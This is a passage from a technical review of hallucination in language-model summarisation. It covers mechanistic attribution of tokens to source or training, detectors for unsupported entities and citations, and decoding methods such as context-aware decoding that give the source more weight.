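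summed over all heads and all tokens in the passage. Subtracting this from the update blocks the direct route from the passage to the word being written, while the text itself stays in the prompt.

The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Where a model had stated a fact correctly from the evidence, blocking the route reduced the share of responses containing that fact from 100% to between 10% and 17%. Another test used real hallucinations from RAGTruth, and the models continued each text from just before the false statement. They chose the supported fact in about 62% of cases when the evidence was available and in 8% to 14% when the route was blocked.

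Some of these continuations still went wrong. When the researchers boosted the evidence's contribution at the decisive token, using a weight of four, 57.5% of the continuations stated the supported fact, compared with 28.8% with no boost and 25% with a random change of the same size. In many of these cases, the evidence was influencing the prediction, but too weakly to determine the word. The experiment doesn't show whether the competing word came from training or from something else in the prompt.

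### A different picture from citations

If hallucinations come from too much recall, strong feed-forward activity should be a bad sign. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found the opposite for citations. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and cite a document by number in each sentence. At each citation number they calculated four scores:

- contextual alignment, which resembles the context score in *ReDeEP* but weights every source token by its attention instead of averaging the top 10%;
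- attention to the first token of the input, which often receives a lot of attention although it says little about the content;
- parametric force, ‖f‖, the length of the vector f that a feed-forward network adds;
- pathway alignment, (a · f) / (‖a‖ ‖f‖), the cosine similarity between the attention update a and the feed-forward update f.

Correct citations had higher parametric force than false ones in both models. Dassen and colleagues conclude that feed-forward activity can help a model use its sources if it works together with attention. Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token. Wu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in retrieval heads when models hallucinated.

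A simple classifier using the four scores detected false citations with an AUROC of 0.715 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.737 on the 8-billion one. The team's own version of the two *ReDeEP* scores reached 0.668 and 0.536 on the same models. An ordinary entropy measure, which needs no access to the model's internals, reached 0.671 on the larger model. On that model, only a third of the citations that the best detector flagged were false.

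The paper also argues that the mechanism changes with model size. In the smaller model, attention and feed-forward updates were more closely aligned for correct citations. In the larger model, the best classifier associated correct citations with less alignment, but the other two associated them with more, so this is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

*FACTUM* doesn't flatly contradict *ReDeEP*, because it measures the size of the feed-forward update and not its effect on the predicted words. Citation numbers are also unusual tokens, because a model can't have learned in training which document would be number 2 in a new prompt. Strong feed-forward activity at a citation number can therefore hardly be simple recall. In a summary, such activity is not by itself a sign that the model ignored the source.

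### Does a head have a fixed role?

Calling a head a "copying" or "recall" head implies that it does the same job in every text. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, using heads that earlier researchers had linked to factual answers. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the start of the sentence for the model to complete. The model can copy the false word or give the true one from training.

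GPT-2 gave the true answer for only 412 of 10,000 prompts that contained a false statement. When the researchers multiplied the relevant heads' attention to the false word by ten, the number rose to 5,274. The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, rather than switch the model from the prompt to stored knowledge. When the prompt contained a true statement, the same change made GPT-2 less likely to repeat it, and its accuracy fell below 70%.

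Much of the apparent recall also turned out to be copying from another part of the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the correct answer appeared in the name of the subject, as "Toyota" does in "Toyota Camry". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the correct answer for 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the other prompts.

In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, one head favoured the copied falsehood when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all topics was close to zero, so a search for important heads could easily have missed it. Campregher and colleagues tested only two older models on one-word answers, but their results are still a good reason to check a supposed recall head on texts where the source and training agree, as well as on texts where they conflict.

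Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, raises a broader objection to how researchers assign roles to heads. They often do so after showing that removing a head harms a behaviour, that its output contains readable information about the task, and that restoring its output repairs the harm. Quirke added a fourth test, which moves the head's output into a different prompt to see whether the answer changes as expected.

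One head in a Qwen model met the first three conditions on sums with clock times. Restoring its output repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21. As a control, moving in the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

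No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, all short problems such as arithmetic and comparisons, so other heads may well pass. The distinction still applies to retrieval heads, because disabling them shows that a model needs them to find a fact, but not exactly what each one carries. A stronger test would run the model on two versions of the article about the London rally, one naming Khan and the other Ahmed. The experimenter would replace the retrieval heads' output in the Khan run with their output from the Ahmed run and see whether the surname in the summary changed.

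Chen and colleagues did something similar with the model's full vectors instead of individual heads. They altered the evidence in a prompt, then added back the difference the original evidence had made to the vectors. This restored the original behaviour in 81% of cases on average, compared with 34% and 21% for two control changes.

### Evidence from summaries

Most of this research used tasks other than summarisation. Wu's team and Lin, Li and colleagues identified retrieval heads with needle tests and examined them further with question answering and reasoning problems. The work on in-context and parametric heads concerns question answering, and *FACTUM* examined only citation numbers. No one has shown that these results hold for the words of a summary. Sun and colleagues used RAGTruth, which includes news summaries, but they report one combined result for all its tasks.

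A model answering a question can use the question to find the relevant fact, but a summariser has to choose which facts to report and may reword them or combine several sentences. Several passages may also support the same word, so there is no single correct passage to score against.

Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters) before and after fine-tuning it for summarisation on CNN/DailyMail. He calculated the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens. Entropy fell in 62% of the heads, which Mishra interprets as a shift towards selecting important content.

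That is possible, but lower entropy doesn't show which tokens received the attention. A head could have become more focused on the article, on the last few words of the summary or on the first token of the input. If fine-tuning had changed the heads at random, entropy would have fallen in about half of them anyway. Mishra did not disable any heads to see whether the summaries changed, and says that limited computing resources ruled out a full causal analysis.

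He also describes a "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5, although elsewhere in the paper he reports the largest changes in layers 5 to 8. He tested the circuit by fine-tuning small additions to the weights in only those three layers. The ROUGE-2 score was 7.9, compared with 5.0 for the standard version of the same method. But the two runs used different training settings, and he didn't try three other layers for comparison.

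The model was also a poor summariser. Full fine-tuning raised its ROUGE-2 score from 5.7 to 8.9, but using an article's opening sentences as the summary scores 11 on the CNN part of the dataset and 18 on the Daily Mail part. Today's summarisers have billions of parameters, and Campregher's team found that the behaviour of heads varied more between topics in the larger of their two models. Researchers could look for a similar result in a current model, but they can't assume that the 62% figure applies to it.

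Ma and Okazaki (2026) report a less direct result in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They had a model respond to ordinary user requests, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and trained it to prefer the normal responses. For comparison, they repeated this with the same number of other heads disabled. If retrieval heads were especially important for summarising, the first kind of training should have helped summaries most. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

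| Heads disabled to produce the worse responses | Citing sources | Ranking passages | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 |
| Retrieval heads | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| Other heads | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
| Random heads | 3.9 | 10.8 | 34.1 |

All three kinds of training improved the summaries, but the kind based on retrieval heads improved them least. It had a clear advantage only in tasks that depend on locating a specific passage. The experiment measured the effect of training, not which heads the model uses as it writes, so it can't rule out that retrieval heads are important for summarising. But the results suggest that heads identified by exact copying are a better guide to how a model finds a passage than to how it summarises a document.

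## What a token's origin says about whether to trust it

Even if researchers could identify the attention heads that produced "Khan", readers of the summary would still not know whether the article supports the name or whether the name is correct. A token can depend on the source or not, be supported by it or not, and be true or false, in any combination.

| Depends on the source | Supported by the source | True | Example |
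|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "mayoral" in BART's summary of the London rally |
| Yes | Yes | No | "water has a smell", taken from a passage with that claim |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Cameron", when the article mentions only "the prime minister" |
| Yes | No | No | Dujardin's retirement, when it is her horse that will retire |
| No | Yes | Yes | "Khan" after "Labour's Sadiq" |
| No | Yes | No | "brains" after "People use only 10% of their", when the article repeats this myth |
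| No | No | Yes | "water is odourless", when the passage claims that it has a smell |
| No | No | No | "South Korea" as the home of a writer described in the article as French |

The "mayoral", "Cameron", "Khan" and Dujardin examples come from Xu and Durrett. The brain example is invented, and the two water examples are adapted from one by Bao and colleagues. The first column is an assumption for these last three examples and for the one about the writer's nationality.

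"Cameron" is a borderline case, because a reader who knows who was prime minister could confirm the name from the article. Maynez and colleagues discuss a similar example, an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. They count "President Obama" in a summary as a hallucination, although a journalist would write it without hesitation.

### Predicting whether a name is true

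A token's origin might still be useful evidence of its truth, even if it can't settle the matter. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this on entities, which include people, places, dates and numbers. For an entity with tokens e₁, e₂, …, they calculated two probabilities:

prior = Π P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c)

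posterior = Π P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c, source)

Here c is the rest of the summary, including the words after the entity, so this prior uses more text than one calculated from the prefix alone. Cao's team took the prior from pre-trained BART. For the posterior, they masked one entity in each XSum reference summary and trained another copy of BART to restore the full summary from the article and the remaining words. Both probabilities come from models that fill in masked text, not from the summariser that wrote the entity. The team preferred this because a model given only the prefix may assign a correct name a low probability just because the sentence could continue in many ways.

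They then had BART summarise 800 XSum articles. Five people labelled the 2,838 entities in the summaries, using Wikipedia and Google to check those that the article didn't support.

| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", in a story about its giant panda |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", for a park whose city the article doesn't name |
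| Unsupported and not verified as true | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", as the name of the Sydney cafe where a gunman took hostages |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a victim's home town, as the site of a power station collapse |

About half of the additions were true. Maynez's team had found that about nine in ten summaries with hallucinations were wrong, even for the best of their models. BART was a stronger model, but the two teams also counted differently. Maynez's team judged whole summaries and required all three annotators to agree that a summary was true, so one false detail could make a summary count as wrong even if its other additions were correct. Cao's team judged each entity separately. Their third category may also contain some true but obscure details, because annotators put an entity there if they found nothing about it online.

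The team expected the source to do little to raise the probability of a false entity, so they described each entity by its prior, its posterior and whether it appears in the article. Their classifier predicts a new entity's label from the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values. One version predicts whether an entity is hallucinated, and another whether it is true.

### What the probabilities add to word overlap

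Cao and colleagues compared the classifier with two simpler rules on the 30% of entities they set aside for testing. The first rule treats any entity that isn't in the article as both hallucinated and false. The second does so only if the entity's prior is also higher than its posterior. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds, and averaged the score over the two possible labels.

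| Method | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: F1 | Truth: accuracy | Truth: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9% | 91.7 | 81.3% | 74.2 |
| Prior higher than posterior | 74.2% | 55.0 | 84.5% | 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 91.9 | 91.0% | 81.8 |

For detecting hallucinations, the probabilities add almost nothing to checking whether the name is in the article. They do help in judging truth, because word overlap treats every true addition, such as "Cardiff", as an error. The gain in accuracy overstates this benefit, because about 85% of the entities were true, and a rule that called every entity true would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than word overlap. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, since that rule would score below 50.

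The prior also contributed little to the result. Without it, the F1 score for truth fell only from 81.8 to 80.1, whereas without the posterior it fell to 70.3. The average posterior was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for unverified ones. Dependence on the source is the gap between the prior and the posterior, so an entity's probability given the article mattered more than how much the article had changed that probability. The unverified entities mostly had a low prior as well as a low posterior, so pre-trained BART did not generally favour them strongly.

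A name can also have a high posterior without support from the article. When Cao's team trained their gap-filling model on CNN/DailyMail instead of XSum, many true additions received a much lower posterior, although the model still had the article. The XSum version had evidently learned these facts from the BBC's summaries. In the training examples most similar to the article, the entities whose posteriors differed most appeared an average of 2.2 times in XSum and 0.8 times in CNN/DailyMail. The method may therefore work less well on documents from other publishers.

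When the classifier sorted entities into supported, true but unsupported, and unverified, it found 56% of the unverified entities, and 71% of its "unverified" labels were correct. Only 61% of its "true but unsupported" labels were correct. The team also left the 55 misrepresentations out of these tests, so the results don't show whether the method would catch an error like "Swansea", where the name is in the article but the claim is wrong.

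### Whether true additions belong in a summary

Maynez's team wrote in 2020 that researchers had reached no consensus on whether a summary may include true information from outside the source. They favoured allowing it if it improves the summary, and noted that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Cao's team agreed, and in one of their examples BART expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps a reader who doesn't know who he is. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also suggests that true additions could improve summaries.

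Bao's team take the stricter view that a statement can be true and still be a hallucination, and *HALoGEN* (2025) applies the same rule to summaries. This makes sense if the reader wants to know what a document contains. If a company's report omits a real risk, a summary that mentions it would mislead someone checking whether the company disclosed it. The strict rule is also safer when half of the additions are false, as in Cao's data, because readers can't use the article to identify the false ones.

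The disagreement is largely about what a summary is for. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who calls something a hallucination should first specify the reference and how to resolve conflicts between sources of knowledge. In its example of a news story about a company's earnings, the article is the only authority, so outside knowledge can't override it.

A news publisher could reasonably choose a looser policy, since its own journalists add titles and first names. But such facts can go out of date, and a model that learned who held an office two years ago may add the wrong title to today's story.

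In medicine, it is hard to separate additions from interpretations. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, checked notes a language model had written from 100 doctor-patient conversations. When they told an automatic judge to accept only explicit statements, it classed 35.2% of the content as hallucinated. When they allowed inferences that a trained clinician would draw and gave the judge a medical knowledge base, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% found by human annotators. The researchers work for Augnito, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in the lower figure.

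Some of their examples are hard to dispute. A patient who takes Zestril does take lisinopril, which is the same drug. Others are less clear, such as "alert, in no acute distress", which the looser rule accepts although the doctor in the transcript said nothing like it. The phrase is standard in medical notes, so a model could easily produce it from its training. The same note turns "smoked for about fifteen years" into a "15 pack-year history", which is correct only if the patient smoked a pack a day.

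For clinical notes, *AgenticSum* (2026) does the opposite and requires explicit, unambiguous support for every statement. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried rules that vary with the type of document. They accepted clinical interpretation in consultation summaries, but in radiology reports they rejected any diagnosis or recommendation that wasn't in the findings. The stricter rule for radiology seems sensible, because a doctor may use the report to make the diagnosis.

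Additions are least acceptable in summaries of legal records. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues from court judgments, counts an output as correct only if everything in it appears in the judgment. Adding a statute that the judgment doesn't mention would misstate the judge's reasoning, even if the statute were relevant. The experts in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) instead rated how consistent each summary was with an Indian court's judgment. A true addition could pass this consistency test but fail the stricter test in the first paper.

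### How much of a current summary is unsupported

Recent measurements use different rules and count different things. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined existing datasets in which people marked the unsupported words. Bedi's team counted sentences in medical summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, using labels from GPT-5.

| Summaries | Unit | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench (ten large language models) | Words | 15.4% |
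| RAGTruth (large language models) | Words | 3.0% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | Sentences | 4.4% |
| Biomedical articles | Sentences | 4.4% |
| Hospital stays | Sentences | 6.1% |
| Radiology findings | Sentences | 6.6% |
| Discharge summaries | Sentences | 8.5% |

The same calculation gives 46.6% for the older summarisers that Maynez's team studied, so the problem has probably become much smaller. However, the fivefold difference between FaithBench and RAGTruth is a reason not to quote a single rate. Huang and Lane attribute such differences partly to annotation rules and partly to the models that wrote the text.

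A low rate per sentence can still mean several errors per document. The discharge summaries averaged about 36 sentences, so a rate of 8.5% means about three unsupported sentences per summary. Bedi and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with two clinicians about which documents contained a hallucination roughly as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, but agreement on individual sentences was lower.

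Newer models don't necessarily stay closer to the source. Bedi's team's system had to flag about 14% of sentences when Llama wrote the summaries, but between 37% and 62% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini did, to keep the risk of missing a hallucination the same. The team suggests that these newer models write more sentences that the source only partly supports. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

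True additions may be much rarer when the instructions forbid them. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models investigate company filings and health data, and counted findings that were true but couldn't have come from the data. Most models had none, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.1%. The task was data analysis, and the prompt restricted the models to patterns in the data, so an open request for a summary might well produce more.

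### Errors of reading and errors from training

None of these rates measures how many errors came from the model's prior. *HALoGEN* comes closest by separating mistakes about the source from facts added to it. Among the models it calls high-utility, 83% of the hallucinations in summaries were mistakes about the source and 17% were outside facts. For OLMo 7B, a smaller model, outside facts made up 46% of a sample of 50. By contrast, the summarisers of 2020 added material far more often than they misrepresented the source, although they had learned from XSum's unusual reference summaries.

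The two categories don't identify causes, so training may have caused more than 17% of the errors. When BART gave people the nationality their names suggested, it contradicted the article. *HALoGEN* would count this as a mistake about the source, although the association came from pre-training. Conversely, "UCI" was an outside fact in the summary about Atherton, but BART needed two sentences of the article to produce it.

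To count how often each cause produces an error, researchers would have to run the removal or alteration tests on confirmed errors. A wrong word that becomes probable only with the article would suggest that the model misread the article. Cao's team had the probabilities and labels for such a count, but they excluded the misrepresentations. Detectors that use internal signals don't provide this count either, because researchers score them on finding unsupported text, not on identifying its cause.

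### What a reviewer can infer from a flag

If a tool marks "Khan" as predictable without the article, the reviewer can infer that the model didn't need the article to write the name, but not that the name is wrong. A model that can fill in names from memory will be right as long as the document matches what it learned, so predictable names, dates and figures are worth checking more closely when a document reports something unexpected.

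If the tool marks a word as source-dependent, the article influenced that word, but the reviewer still has to check the claim. A summary can take two events from the article and reverse cause and effect, as in "the strike led to the closure" when the article reports that the closure led to the strike. Liu and colleagues list reversed causes, changed quantities and altered time order among the subtle distortions that remain hard to detect. A low posterior is a better warning sign, at least for names in BBC-style summaries, but Cao's classifier missed 44% of the unverified entities even when it used the posterior.

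Other tools, which compare the summary with the source and flag unsupported words, are also unreliable. The best of the five methods that Huang and Lane tested at the word level had an average F1 of 0.52 out of 1 across six tasks. On FaithBench's summaries, the best score was 0.39. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 on summaries from that dataset but only 0.32 on FaithBench. Some of the apparent failures are disagreements about where an error begins and ends, or mistakes in the human labels. GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped at least partly with 75% of the passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane still warn against relying on such detectors for high-stakes decisions.

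Flagging whole sentences can catch more errors, but it also produces false alarms. The system built by Bedi's team caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported sentences in Llama's summaries, but its published rates imply that only about a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported. It also flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians identified. In a small trial, however, three clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, so the flags may not have led to more corrections.

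A reviewer should also judge each sentence before judging the summary, because people seem to accept a summary when most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models check individual sentences in summaries that people had rated as a whole. In one of the four benchmarks, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, compared with 2% to 14% in the other three. An annotator reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences from the first benchmark and found 22 unfaithful.

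For each claim, the reviewer therefore has to find the supporting passage and check who did what, when and how much. If no passage supports the claim, as with "Cardiff", the reviewer needs an outside source to check whether it is true, and whether it may stay depends on the summary's purpose. Flags on tokens cannot show what the summary leaves out, and reviewers often miss omissions too. Without assistance, the clinicians in the trial noticed only half of the important ones.

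## Changing how words are chosen so that the source counts for more

Researchers have also tried to keep unsupported words out of a summary while the model is writing it. At each step, they compare the model's predictions with and without the source, as in the removal test, and use the difference to choose the next token. A rule for choosing tokens is called a decoding method, and this one needs no retraining. If unsupported words come mainly from the prior, penalising the words it favours should make summaries more faithful, so the results also test that diagnosis.

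### Penalising the prior when the model is uncertain

A summariser that is unsure how to continue may fall back on words that were common in its training text. On this hypothesis, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, designed conditional PMI decoding, which gives each candidate token y the score

score(y) = log p(y | source, prefix) − λ · u · log p(y | prefix).

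Here u is 1 if the entropy of the full prediction is at least a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method ranks tokens by their ordinary probability when u is 0, and by their PMI when u and λ are both 1. The prior comes from a separate language model trained on XSum articles and summaries, not from the summariser with its source removed.

To check the link between unsupported words and uncertainty, the team used the 500 human-written XSum summaries in which Maynez's annotators had marked unsupported words. BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. An appendix lists these figures under the paper's other model, a transformer trained on XSum, but both models had higher entropy at the first unsupported token. At later tokens in an unsupported passage, entropy was about the same as at supported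 tokens. This fits the "Melquíades" example, where the first pieces of the name made the rest predictable. But journalists wrote these summaries, so the high entropy shows that BART couldn't predict a fact missing from the article, not that it was about to invent one.

The method had very little effect on BART's own summaries. FACTScore, which relies on an automatic detector of unsupported tokens, rose from 0.126 to 0.128. FactCC, which uses a classifier trained on CNN/DailyMail, fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The team trust FACTScore more because its detector was trained for XSum. On the annotated summaries, the method lowered the scores of supported and unsupported tokens equally, by 0.07 on average. The penalty was larger only at the first unsupported token, where it was 0.13. That figure may be optimistic, because the team chose λ and τ on the same 500 summaries, partly by how improbable these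 settings made the first unsupported tokens.

One article reports that a drunk driver killed a man on a motorbike. With conditional PMI decoding, the XSum-trained transformer wrote that the driver "crashed into a car which killed a couple". The word "couple" appears in the article where the driver claims to have drunk "a couple of pints". If the model took the word from there, the method favoured a token that depended on the source but that the source did not support.

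### Strengthening what the source adds

Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, makes a correction at every token and takes both predictions from the same model:

new p(y) ∝ p(y | source, prefix) × [p(y | source, prefix) / p(y | prefix)]^α.

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. In logarithms, the rule adds α times the PMI to the token's ordinary log probability. Shi's team set α to 0.5 for summaries. With three invented tokens, this gives:

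| Token | With the source | Without the source | Square root of the ratio | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Token A is the most probable under the full prediction, but the rule chooses B because the source made B seven times as probable. The rule leaves a prediction unchanged if the source has no effect on it, so "Khan" after "Labour's Sadiq" would keep its probability of 0.99.

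Models without instruction tuning gained the most. On XSum, LLaMA-30B's score from FactKB, a classifier that judges whether a text supports its summary, rose from 47.7 to 66.4. The score for the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned, rose only from 29.8 to 35.0. Both models' ROUGE-L scores also rose.

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the test on eight models, with α at 0.3 for the main results. FactKB scores on XSum rose from 38.9 to 53.8 for LLaMA-7B and from 55.7 to 63.4 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model, so instruction training alone doesn't remove the benefit. The larger FLAN-T5 rose only from 54.8 to 54.9, and on CNN/DailyMail both FLAN-T5 models scored slightly lower with the correction. The larger FLAN-T5's uncorrected XSum score was 25 points higher in this study than in the original one,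 which suggests that details such as the prompt and the sampling settings can affect the score more than the correction does.

The second prediction has a cost. On Xu's hardware, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

### How much of the gain comes from less random choices

Both studies drew each token at random according to its probability, after excluding the least likely ones. Context-aware decoding tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so it also makes unlucky draws less common. Such draws don't occur when a model always takes the most probable token.

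Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, tried context-aware decoding both ways on the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, another trained model that rates how well a source supports a text.

| Dataset | Random draw | Random draw, corrected | Most probable token | Most probable token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
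| XSum | 0.545 | 0.621 | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.706 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.828 |
| Newsroom | 0.636 | 0.694 | 0.765 | 0.746 |

The correction improved summaries made with random draws, but taking the most probable token instead improved them much more. Once the model did that, the correction made the summaries slightly worse. The pattern is the same on all three datasets, though the XSum articles in this study were easier than usual to summarise faithfully because they had the reference summary added back at the top.

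*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) reports the same for Llama 3 70B. When the model always chose the most probable token, context-aware decoding lowered AlignScore from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN/DailyMail and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. On TofuEval, where the model summarises what a dialogue says about one topic, it raised the score from 76.7 to 83.2. Context-aware decoding can therefore help a fairly recent model, but much of the improvement first reported on news probably came from making word choice less random, not from reducing the influence of training.

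### Faithfulness scores that reward copying

A summariser can also raise its faithfulness score by copying more. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, used a randomly chosen sentence from each XSum article as its summary. These sentences scored 97.64 out of 100 on AlignScore, a measure of faithfulness, compared with 60.02 for BART's summaries. The high score is correct, since an article supports its own sentences. But the random sentences had a ROUGE-L score of only 11.1 against the reference summaries, compared with 35.9 for BART's summaries.

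Context-aware decoding favours words that the source makes more probable, many of which appear in the source. In the FLAN-T5 test on CNN/DailyMail, the correction raised the ROUGE-L overlap between summary and article from 0.146 to 0.173 even though AlignScore fell. Longer summaries could explain some of that increase. None of these studies ran the random-sentence test on FactKB, so it isn't clear how much of LLaMA's 19-point gain reflects copying.

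The effect on summary quality depends on the dataset's reference summaries. When Xu raised α from 0 to 0.5, average ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 27.3 on CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries borrow heavily from the articles. On two datasets with more abstractive summaries, written to answer a question, ROUGE-L fell by about a point while FactKB rose by four to six points.

### When the prior was right

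The example with A, B and C doesn't show that B is the correct word. Suppose instead that A has a probability of 0.60 both with and without the source, while adding the source raises B from 0.05 to 0.35 and lowers C from 0.35 to 0.05. A is now clearly the best choice given the source, but context-aware decoding gives B 0.60 and A only 0.39. A correct word that the model could have predicted without the source can therefore be ranked below a word that the source made more likely.

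Very small priors make this worse. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to 1% has a product of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which ranks it above A at 0.60. Vakilian's team had found the same weakness in log ratios. Such a token could easily spoil a sentence, but restricting the choice to tokens that are reasonably probable under the full prediction would exclude it.

In practice, context-aware decoding has harmed correct answers more than fluency. Khandelwal and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B questions with passages that either contradicted or agreed with what it had learned in training. The method raised accuracy on the contradictory passages from 51.6% to 79.6%, but lowered it on the passages that agreed from 88.2% to 64.0%. The researchers used an α of 1, twice the usual value for summaries.

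Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, found a milder form of this trade-off in six newer models, including four versions of Qwen 3. Context-aware decoding scored 7.8 points higher on altered passages and 2.1 points lower on ordinary ones. The losses came from answers that the passage already supported, and were larger when, as with "Khan", the model would probably have given the same answer without the passage.

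One remedy is to let the model answer normally and keep the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, the system tries a corrected answer and checks that too. It rejects answers from memory when the passage better supports a different one. This raised scores by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. The improvement comes largely from checking whether the passage supports an answer before penalising what the model would say from training alone. Summaries are harder to check this way because a faithful sentence may share few exact phrases with its article.

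### Deciding what to leave in the comparison

An article on the economy makes words common in economic news more likely, whatever the article reports. A prior calculated from the prefix alone may not capture this effect. In one of Chae's examples, the article reports that a business group expects many Scottish firms to have a successful 2017, but conditional PMI decoding produces a summary in which the group "has issued a warning about the outlook for the economy".

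Domain-conditional PMI, the method proposed by Chae and colleagues, therefore leaves the topic in the comparison. It takes three keywords from the article, such as "economy", "businesses" and "GDP", and adds them to both predictions:

score(y) = log p(y | source, keywords, prefix) − λ · u · log p(y | keywords, prefix).

The keywords raise the prior for "warning", so the penalty on that word is larger. The new summary says the group expects a "successful" year.

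On the XSum test set, AlignScore was 60.02 for ordinary beam search, 60.09 for conditional PMI decoding and 60.78 for the new method. ROUGE-L barely changed. Chae's team call the improvements relatively modest. They also examined summaries of 500 articles and found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords didn't represent the subject well. Another 57 had the right subject but got names, numbers or statistics wrong, and knowing the topic does little to correct such errors.

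Prompted models raise a related problem, because deleting a passage also changes the instruction that refers to it. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, separated the two effects in question answering. They either replaced the passage with one from another question, or kept it and told the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. Replacing the passage lowered the log probability of the model's answers more than changing the instruction did, by a median ratio of 22 across six models. This supports using removal as a diagnosis, because most of the measured effect comes from the text.

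They then built both comparisons into the decoding rule, with a separate strength for each. The combined rule gained 7.2 points on altered passages, almost as much as context-aware decoding. On ordinary passages, it gained 0.8 points instead of losing 2.1. The instruction has its largest effect when the passage contradicts what the model remembers, so strengthening it does little harm when the two agree.

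### Adjusting the correction for each token

A fixed α applies the same correction to every word, even where the predictions with and without the source don't conflict. AdaCAD, a 2025 method that Khandelwal's team describe, sets α at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, so the correction is stronger where they differ more. *CoCoA* adds measures of how much the source reduces entropy and how far the top token leads the runner-up. The AlignScores below are for Llama 3 70B.

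| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 91.4 | 85.3 | 76.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 91.0 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| AdaCAD | 95.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| CoCoA | 95.7 | 87.9 | 86.3 |

Varying the strength avoids the losses on news and keeps the gain on TofuEval. The *CoCoA* results are hard to interpret, however, because the published formula is a weighted mixture of the full prediction and the prior. Such a mixture can't give the source more weight than the full prediction does, as the large gains on contradictory passages would require. The software presumably does something different.

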